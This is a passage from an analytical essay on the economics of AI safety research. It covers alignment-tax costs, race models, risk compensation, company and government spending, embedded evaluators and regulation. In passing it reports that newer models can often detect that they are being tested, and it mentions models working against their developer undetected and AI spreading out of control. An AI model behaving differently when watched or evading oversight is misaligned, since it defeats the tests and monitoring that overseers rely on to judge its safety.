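Lower costs therefore help only if they fall below what somebody is willing to pay. If the company that spends $1 billion a year on answering queries expects a filter to save it $50 million a year in lawsuits and lost customers, it will reject the filter that costs $237 million and buy the one that costs $10 million. If it expects to save only $5 million, it will reject both, and the research that made the filter cheaper will not have affected its decision. RLHF never had this problem because it made the product better. The EA Forum's entry on the alignment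 tax credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that one can also get developers to pay the tax, for example by persuading them or helping them coordinate, as well as make it smaller.

On the other hand, a company that pays for a safeguard has a reason to want its competitors to use it. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance per year of an accident that would cost every one of them $1 billion, because customers would lose trust and governments would restrict the whole industry. A safeguard that halves the chance saves its inventor an average of $10 million a year if only the inventor uses it, and $50 million if all five do. The closest parallel in the solar case is the climate benefit, which Germany shares wherever the panels are installed.

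The gain shrinks if developers respond to a better safeguard by taking more risk. When Anthropic announced the first version of its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it hoped they would let it release models that could otherwise give significant help to people trying to make weapons. That may be reasonable, but part of the benefit then goes into more powerful products rather than lower risk.

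Safety work can also speed up AI development directly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. One commenter objected that RLHF was most of the reason for ChatGPT's success, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Another commenter argued that the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway.

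The second view seems more plausible, because a technique that improves a product so much at so little cost was unlikely to stay undiscovered for long. But if others would soon have built RLHF anyway, the researchers deserve less credit for its safety benefits as well as less blame for the race. The objection also applies to other safety techniques, because companies most readily adopt those that improve their products, and these are the most likely to speed up the development that worries people. Cheap solar panels raise no comparable problem, since few people object to having more electricity.

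The final difference is how long the benefit lasts. A solar panel from 2007 still produces power, and knowing how to make it stayed useful for years. But an AI safety technique may stop working on the next model. Petri works only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and newer models can often detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to counter this in January, three months after the original release. Version 3 followed in May, with an add-on that runs tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use.

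Some techniques do carry over. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but those models were fairly small, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Experience with one generation of memory chips usually helped little with the next, which is another reason for caution.

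Research that costs $20 million and saves developers $5 million a year will save them $100 million if it stays useful for 20 years, but only $15 million, less than it cost, if it is obsolete after three. Buyers of solar panels could expect them to reach a break-even price, but an AI developer can't expect a similar end point while its models keep changing, because part of the safety tax comes back with each new model.

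## Whether one AI company would pay

For an AI company to gain from funding research into a cheaper safety technique, its own share of the benefit, plus any side benefits, has to exceed the cost. Germany faced the same condition with solar panels. But an AI company is often the largest user of its own safeguards, so a company that funds the research gets much of the saving itself.

### A safeguard that adds 20%

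A hypothetical AI company spends $10 billion a year on computing and runs a safeguard that adds 20%, or $2 billion. Research could cut the extra cost to 1%, or $100 million, which would save the company $1.9 billion a year. If the result stayed useful for three years, the company would save $5.7 billion. Research costing $500 million would therefore be worth funding even with a one-in-ten chance of success, since the expected saving would be $570 million.

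Four rivals of the same size may copy the technique and save $7.6 billion a year between them. The company that paid for it would then get only 20% of the total saving, but it would still save $1.9 billion a year itself, so it should pay regardless of how much its rivals gain.

These figures aren't far from real ones. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that only $2.38 billion of that went on serving customers, and a filter that checks customers' queries adds to this cost. At that rate, serving customers costs about $4.8 billion a year, and cutting the filter's cost from 20% to 1% of that would save about $900 million. Anthropic's classifiers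 have become cheaper by roughly that proportion, and a saving of this size could justify the research even if the company ignored the benefit to everyone else.

A company that doesn't run the safeguard has no bill to cut, so it gains only if the research makes the safeguard cheap enough to be worth using. If the safeguard is worth $v$ billion dollars a year to the company itself, its yearly gain from the research, also in billions, is

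$$\max(v - 0.1,\ 0) - \max(v - 2,\ 0).$$

| Yearly value of the safeguard to the company | Would it pay $2 billion? | Would it pay $100 million? | Yearly gain from the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Yes | Yes | $1.9 billion |
| $500 million | No | Yes | $400 million |
| $50 million | No | No | Nothing |

This calculation leaves out the harm that the safeguard prevents to strangers. Even if preventing that harm were worth $20 billion a year to the rest of the world, the company in the last row would gain nothing by making the safeguard cheaper.

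So companies are likely to underinvest most in techniques that no customer, insurer or law requires. A bank that buys an AI system will probably insist that it doesn't leak account details, which gives the supplier good reason to find a cheap way to prevent leaks. Hardly any customer will ask whether the system would sabotage safety research inside the company that made it. A company may still pay to test for this because its leaders care about it, or because it wants to hire people who do. A legal duty would make the decision to invest easier, since a company that must use a safeguard wants it to be cheap.

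AI companies compete with each other, whereas Germany wasn't competing with Pakistan when it subsidized solar power. A saving that all the companies share may therefore end up with their customers, as tends to happen among solar panel makers. A company that expected this would either skip the research or keep the result secret.

This is probably a minor worry for the leading AI companies at the moment. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, so competition hasn't pushed its prices close to its costs. Anthropic also has more demand than its chips can meet, so if it had a filter that needs less computing power, it could use what it saved to serve paying customers. Both could change if chips become plentiful.

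### What a race does to the incentive

Researchers have built several models of companies or countries racing to develop AI. No company in the models below chooses whether to fund research that makes safety cheaper for everybody, so the models don't show directly whether anyone would. But they do help a company work out what its rivals will do with a technique, which it should consider before publishing.

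In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) considered several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be so powerful that each team would skimp on safety if necessary to finish first. In their model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each minds losing to another. It grows most when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other. *Information in Risky Technology Races* suggests instead that public knowledge of what each side can do helps, at least early in a race.

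For Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, responsible development is a collective action problem. Companies may prefer to be careful but fear losing ground to others that aren't. Five things make cooperation more likely:

- confidence that the others will cooperate
- a larger gain if everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
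- a smaller reward for taking advantage of companies that do
- a worse outcome if nobody cooperates

Cheaper techniques mainly help with the third. In the invented example, a company that adopts the safeguard while its rivals don't is $2 billion a year worse off before the research and $100 million worse off after it.

The most detailed recent model is by an economist, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It has $N$ identical labs. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all, and a lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab decides how much computing power to put into making its models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if

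$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $V$ is how much a month's delay lowers the total hazard, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chances, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept the delay whenever $V \ge r$.

The $N$ in front of $r$ comes from the captured share. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry, so a delay must lower the hazard three times as much to be worthwhile, before counting the second term. That term is what a lab loses when rivals get ahead. In Gan's main case, labs under a common rule would wait if a month's delay lowered the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing lab would wait only if it lowered the hazard by 8.3 points. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming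 to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race as fast as they do in the scenario. These percentages are therefore not forecasts. The comparison between the two conditions depends much less on the scenario, because any lab that bears only part of the risk and gains by being first will go faster than the labs would if they chose their speed together.

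More competitors usually make this worse. In Gan's main case, the requirement rises from 5.0 with two labs to 10.6 with four. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model in which each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter the market.

### When rivals spend the saving on speed

Suppose a country can deploy either a powerful system with a 25% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it chooses the weaker one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%. If that is low enough to tempt the country into switching, the research has tripled the country's risk. If the researchers had cut the risk to 3%, the country would have switched and been safer than before.

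Road safety researchers call this problem *risk compensation*. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that in races between states, it can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors aren't deploying those technologies yet. If competitors already are, they have nothing riskier to switch to, so making the technologies safer reduces the overall risk.

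Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies a related model to AI companies. It covers a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer at little cost and is available to every company. Competition can cancel the whole benefit, because companies build more capable and more dangerous systems until the risk is as high as before. But the group considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would increase the world's overall risk, because that result requires restrictive assumptions.

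Oddly, sharing a small safety improvement may therefore do more good with a reckless rival than with a careful one. A reckless company is already building the most capable system it can, so the improvement can't lead it to build something much more capable. A careful company may be holding back a model because it is too dangerous, and a somewhat better safeguard may persuade it to release that model. Anthropic hoped its first classifiers would allow this kind of release.

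Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the safety tax into equations. A developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. Its performance is $p = BX_p^{\beta}$, and the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

A large $\theta$ means a large safety tax, because each gain in performance makes safety harder to achieve. Doubling both kinds of computing power multiplies the odds by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, that is 1.19 when $\theta$ is 0.5, but 0.84 when $\theta$ is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper computing therefore makes the world safer only if $\theta$ is less than $\alpha/\beta$. (Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving many examples on a computer, not by a general proof.)

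They also find that a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others often makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy to one developer lowers that risk, because its rivals can no longer compete, leaving it free to be safe.

A better safety technique is different from cheaper computing. It raises $A$ in these equations. If two identical companies are already fairly safe and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the model implies that doubling $A$ cuts each company's chance of causing a disaster by about 37%. The chance would fall by half if spending stayed the same, but each company responds by spending less on safety, which removes about a quarter of the benefit.

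Gan gets a similar figure with a different method. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, racing faster cancels between 26 and 34% of the reduction in risk.

A safeguard can also become cheaper without making anyone safer at first, and the effect then depends on who already uses it. If the cost falls from $2 billion to $100 million, a rival that already runs the safeguard saves $1.9 billion, which it can spend as it likes. If it adds all of that to the $5 billion it was spending on making its models more capable, its research will go about 17% faster, on Gan's assumption that four times the computing power doubles the pace. A rival that didn't run the safeguard saves nothing, but it may now adopt it at the lower price.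 Sharing lowers risk most when it reaches companies like that one, which had little reason to pay for the research themselves.

Sharing a safety technique probably lowers total risk in most cases, though by less than it would if rivals did not change their behavior. The main exception is when a modest improvement lets several careful companies release something much more dangerous than they otherwise would.

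### What companies have paid for

AI companies do give safety techniques away. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how their filters work, and Anthropic released Petri as free software. In August 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models did as well as or better than its own overall, a result that must have been unpleasant to publish but cost little.

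The joint funds are small. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at more than $10 million since late 2023. Anthropic alone spent that much on computing every five hours in the first half of 2026. Some of the fund's money came from philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

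Companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the first round, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. These sums are about what we would expect from free-riding, since companies spend heavily on research that cuts their own bills and give token amounts to research whose benefits everyone shares.

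Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, which makes this harder to judge. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus for investors and described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It said in a blog post that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $5.93 billion in the first half of the year. If the sample week was typical, safety's share would be about $700 million a year.

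That estimate is very rough because it is based on one week, leaves out salaries, and treats all internal use as research. It also covers all safety work, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of that work aims to make techniques cheaper. OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published even a comparable percentage.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that research.

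### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Neither company was required to do this, and it is riskier for a company than publishing a paper because the company doesn't choose what the evaluators will find.

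Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, far more than the joint funds have received. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant dealings with the companies they assess.

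The negotiations since then have been mostly about secrecy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

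These fears may be reasonable. Someone who has seen how one company trains its models would be very useful to another, and that knowledge would spill over for free, as solar know-how did. But the information a company most wants to hide may be what outsiders need to judge how dangerous its models are.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether the company's models could work against it undetected. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to some of its staff, and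 none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the terms a retreat.

Even full access would have limits, because the science of testing is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend, according to both the companies and outside evaluators in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But the agreements are some evidence that an AI company will contribute to safety voluntarily. OpenAI is giving outsiders access to unreleased models and training data, though no law requires it to.

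### Paying for a technique and slowing down

None of this required a company to fall behind its rivals. A cheaper filter saves a company money no matter how fast its rivals move, and working with an evaluator takes staff time and means sharing a few secrets. But how much a company loses by delaying a model depends on what its competitors do in the meantime.

In Gan's model, three equally matched labs each have a 33% chance of winning the prize. If one pauses for a year while the others continue, its chance roughly halves, to about 17%. The other two labs share any safety benefit from the pause, and the industry gains much less safety than if all three had slowed down.

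Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It changed that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while others continue may only leave the lead to less careful ones. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause.

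Anthropic's public prospectus, filed in October, suggests the same thing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but refuses to slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its AI systems to build better ones. The draft also said that Anthropic must release new models frequently to remain competitive.

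Anthropic did postpone training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on its prospectus. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company with more customers than it can serve, though it's impossible to say how large without knowing how long it lasted. Anthropic also had its own reasons to wait, since a thief could have sold the model or used it to compete.

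A company that won't pause for its rivals' benefit may be willing to share a technique with them in exchange for their restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a technology leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous one. No outside authority has to enforce the bargain, because each side does better by keeping it. But it works only if the leader is far enough ahead, and the leading AI companies may be too close together.

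Techniques that are easy to adopt could also reduce how much a company loses by holding back. Suppose a company has to hold back an AI model until it has an adequate safeguard. If it needs a year to develop the safeguard itself, its chance of winning in Gan's model falls from 33% to 17%. If it can adapt one that somebody else has published in two months, its chance falls only to 30%. A company that refuses to wait a year might well accept a two-month delay.

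## Whether one government would pay

An AI company has little reason to consider the harm to strangers that its safety research prevents. A government has more reason, because some of those strangers are its citizens. But most of them live abroad, so a government that funds safety research by itself is in much the same position as Germany was when it subsidized solar panels.

### How much of AI safety is a public good?

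In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) conclude that whether AI safety benefits the whole world, as a stable climate does, depends on the part of safety in question.

A lower risk of disaster fits the definition best. If an AI system might spread out of control across the internet, nobody can remove the danger for France and leave it in place for Kenya. Knowledge from safety research nearly fits the definition too. Companies can restrict it for a while with patents and trade secrets, but safety researchers have usually published their papers and code. Open testing tools and procedures for responding to accidents can also spread without losing their value.

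The resources used in the research are private goods. A chip running a safety experiment in London can't run another one in Beijing at the same time, and the number of specialists is limited.

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, as RLHF did. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can keep monitoring tools, safety tests and shutdown mechanisms fairly separate from work on capabilities. Research on supervising systems that are better than people at the task is much harder to separate. A government may want to keep such research to itself, even though sharing it would make everyone safer.

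How much one government can do alone also depends on the kind of safety work. A way to prove that an AI system will behave as intended would be a best-shot good, which a single country could supply for everyone. Basic safeguards are closer to a weakest-link good, where everyone's protection depends on the country that does the least, and no government can impose safeguards on the others.

Blomquist and colleagues don't recommend any policies, and they leave some of the hardest questions open, including how to share safety advances without spreading dangerous capabilities, how to divide the cost, and how to tell real safety improvements from "safety-washing" (presenting capabilities work as safety work). They also doubt that the term "public good" always helps. Companies may invest less if everyone expects them to give away the results, and making safety the whole world's responsibility could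 take pressure off the few companies and countries that create most of the risk.

### How much would people pay to lower the risk?

A country pays alone only if $B/C$ exceeds $1/s$, so with 3% of the benefit, it pays only if the world gains more than about 33 times what the country spends. Britain would be in roughly that position if each country's benefit were proportional to its income. On the same assumption, the United States, with about a quarter of the world's income, would pay alone only if the world gained more than about 4 times what it spent.

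A ratio of 33 is high for a solar subsidy but might be realistic for research that lowers the chance of a catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), is the best-known attempt to put a value on reducing that chance. American government agencies value saving one life at about $10 million. An average American should therefore be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

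Jones's formula for how much to spend is

$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \eta\,\delta\,V.$$

Here $m$ is the fraction of income that people spend on reducing the risk, and $\delta$ is the chance that AI kills everyone. When spending rises by 1%, the risk falls by $\eta$ percent of its current level. $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so if that life is valued at $10 million, $V$ is about 180. If the risk is 1% and $\eta$ is 0.01, the formula gives 1.8% of income.

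That is only a rough guide, because both $\eta$ and $\delta$ change as people spend more. Jones therefore also specifies how spending lowers the risk. In a slightly rearranged form, his assumption is

$$\delta = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{Y},$$

where $Y$ is total spending, measured in years of income. The table explains the other symbols and gives his inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
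|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything ($\delta_0$) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove ($\varphi$) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's income removes ($\xi$) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline inputs, people should spend 15.8% of their income each year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of income across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

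The calculation includes only the lives of the people who pay, valued at American rates. It excludes foreigners and, in the baseline, future generations. This makes it in effect an estimate of domestic benefits, the right measure for testing whether one government would pay out of self-interest.

However, the baseline result can't be right. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years is almost 1.6 years of income. Jones himself estimates that eliminating all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of income, and this spending eliminates two thirds of that risk. People would therefore be paying 1.6 years of income for something worth 0.4. The reason seems to be that the March 2025 version of the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year to calculate the cost.

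If people have to pay for all ten years and the risk is 1%, the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so they should spend nothing. If the risk is 5%, the first dollar buys about $2.10 worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is about 8% of income a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The published chapter still concludes that Jones's model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most cases, but that conclusion now seems to depend on the risk being well above his baseline.

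*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) arrives at a similar sum. It finds that a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is near the low end of AI experts' estimates. But that is the value of removing the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

### Is the research cheap enough for a small country?

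From Jones's inputs, one can also calculate how much a research programme would have to reduce the chance of extinction before one country gained from it. By his figures, lowering that chance by one in a million is worth about $2.3 billion to Americans. The table assumes that people elsewhere value their lives in proportion to their incomes.

| Who pays | Value to the payer of a one-in-a-million reduction | Reduction that $1 billion must buy |
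|---|---|---|
| The whole world | $9.3 billion | 0.1 in a million |
| The United States (25% of the benefit) | $2.3 billion | 0.4 in a million |
| A country with 3% of the benefit | $280 million | 3.6 in a million |

Under Jones's assumption about effectiveness, applied to American income, spending $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.2 in a million if the total risk is 1%, and by 0.9 in a million if it is 5%. The world as a whole should pay in both cases, but the United States would pay alone only if the risk is 5%, and the smaller country would not pay alone in either case. The ratio of world benefit to cost is 1.7 at the lower risk and 8.5 at the higher one, both far below 33.

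The smaller country should pay only if safety research is more effective than this, and it may well be. Jones assumes that the first billion dollars removes hardly more of the risk than the thousandth billion. But governments have spent very little on safety research so far, so the next billion could fund many promising ideas that nobody has tried. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund that several AI companies contribute to, awarded about £27 million to its first 60 projects. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 1,700 projects. If the total risk is 1%, the country with 3% of the benefit would gain as long as those projects together removed one part in 1,400 of the removable risk, which seems a reasonable hope.

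A government that funded AI safety research could not measure whether the risk of extinction had dropped by a few parts in a million, whereas one that subsidized solar panels could check each year whether the price per watt was falling. Some of the research would also have happened without the government, since companies already pay for techniques that lower their own costs, so the government should count only what it adds.

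This uncertainty may matter less for ordinary harms. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If safety research made such emergencies less common, a finance minister could see the benefit within a few years, and much of it would go to the minister's own country.

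### Waiting for another payer, and fear of helping a rival

Even a government that would gain by paying alone may wait in case someone else pays. The United States is the obvious candidate to pay, because it captures the largest share of the benefit and is home to most of the leading developers. Olson calls a group "privileged" if it has a member that would gain by paying alone, and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes provide safety for everyone while pursuing their own interests. But governments could also wait for the AI companies, which know more about their own systems. Waiting is riskier than it was with solar power, because a safeguard that arrives after a catastrophe can't undo it, whereas solar panels that get cheap five years late still save money from then on.

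A government may also refuse to pay because a rival would benefit. Nobody in Berlin worried much that cheap solar panels would make Pakistan dangerous. If $H$ is the harm a country expects from making its rivals stronger, it pays only when

$$sB + A - H > C.$$

Suppose research costs $1 billion and brings the world $50 billion in benefits, of which the country funding it captures 3%. That country gains $1.5 billion, or $500 million more than it spends. But if it has to publish the research and expects this to help a rival in ways that cost it $600 million, it won't pay for the research.

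If most of the danger comes from AI systems built abroad, a secret safeguard does little for the country that paid for it, because foreign developers can't use it. The inventing country in the ten-country climate example had the same problem, since it gained only if enough other countries got its technology too.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could go wrong:

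- It could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets about something else, such as weaknesses in the power grid.
- It could let one side sabotage the other, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

These dangers vary a lot with the subject. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

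Bucknall and colleagues think two areas of AI safety, verification and protocols, are relatively easy to share. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A treaty can limit what inspectors learn, as the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing observation flights only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an accident. Infrastructure is harder to share because the same computers and software can serve other purposes. Safety tests are also harder to share because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may reveal what a government knows about such weapons.

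Bucknall and colleagues assess the dangers of sharing but not the size of the benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain what everybody already knows, so sharing them may not save anyone much money. Verification could be worth more, because if two rivals can each check that the other is keeping a promise to be careful, both can keep their promises without falling behind. But that makes restraint less of a disadvantage without making safety techniques cheaper.

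*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has wider support and is a little more optimistic. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists research that competitors could share, including some risk evaluations as well as verification and risk-management standards. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information because an accident would hurt everyone. The participants spoke for themselves, not their employers, and nobody committed any money.

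Researchers in rival countries work together without waiting for their governments. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common country for foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign authors.

### What governments pay

Britain probably spends more on AI safety than any other government. DSIT, the country's science and technology ministry, planned to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That is less than £1 a year per resident. Spending 1% of national income, as Jones's conclusion suggests, would take about £30 billion a year.

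In October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to half of AISI's four-year allocation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the money as an investment in Britain's own security and growth. AISI will test new AI systems and develop technical standards, which the government expects to make British businesses more willing to adopt AI. These are side benefits, $A$, of the kind that made Germany's solar subsidies easier to defend at home.

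The rest of the package suggests how much governments prefer benefits they can keep. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British trade association techUK, reports that the budget included about £415 million for AI security. AISI gets 29% of that, and the rest goes to cyber defences, a centre that looks for weaknesses in British computer systems, and protection against biological threats. Other countries may benefit if a British laboratory detects a new disease early, but a stronger firewall at a British hospital doesn't protect hospitals in France. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

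The United States spends much less. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the budget of the equivalent American agency at $10 million a year. AISI's £66 million is roughly nine times as much, although the American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. The comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out safety research paid for by other American agencies. Even so, the country with the most to gain doesn't seem to be the one that pays, contrary to what Bilodeau and Slivinski's waiting game predicts. Similarly, Germany spent far more on solar panels than its share of the benefit could justify.

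Comparable figures for the European Union and China are hard to find. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and China's counterpart to AISI is a network of existing institutions, so safety spending is difficult to separate from other research.

A few governments do share the cost of AI safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and it offers grants of up to £1 million. Canada's AI safety institute and several charities were among the first partners, and Australia's government had joined by February 2026. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the first 60 projects were spread across eight countries and that a second round was due later in the year.

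The fund has no local content rule, so British money can pay for research abroad, just as Germany's tariff paid for Chinese panels. That makes sense if Britain wants the research more than it wants the jobs. Partners also change the calculation. If a country pays only a fraction $f$ of the cost, it gains when

$$sB > fC.$$

If a country gets 3% of the benefit and pays the full cost, the total benefit has to be about 33 times the cost for the country to break even. If it pays half, the benefit has to be about 17 times the cost, and if it pays a tenth, only about 3.3 times. But the Alignment Project has hardly tested these ratios because it is so small. Its whole first round cost less than five months of AISI's budget.

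### Making developers buy safety

A government can also create demand for safety without paying for it, as Germany did for solar power by passing the cost on to electricity customers. A law that requires AI developers to test their models or hire auditors works similarly, because developers pay and then recover what they can from their customers.

The EU has had rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model that took more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.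 Illinois's audit law of July 2026 creates demand for a narrower service, auditing AI developers.

Such laws can pass where a subsidy would fail, because $f$ is small. Illinois has about 1% of the world's income. If its taxpayers funded safety research alone, they would break even only if the world's benefit were 100 times the cost. But most of the leading AI companies are in California and sell all over the world. If people in Illinois bear 1% of the cost of the audits and get 1% of the benefit, they gain whenever the world gains.

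By the same reasoning, a government's own people could gain from rules that cost the world more than they are worth. If people in Illinois bore only half a percent of the cost, they would gain even from audits that cost the world almost twice what they were worth. A developer can also refuse to sell in a place whose rules it dislikes. It would give up far more by leaving the EU, with about 450 million people, than by leaving Illinois, so the EU can probably impose stricter rules.

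### Do suppliers then get cheaper for everyone?

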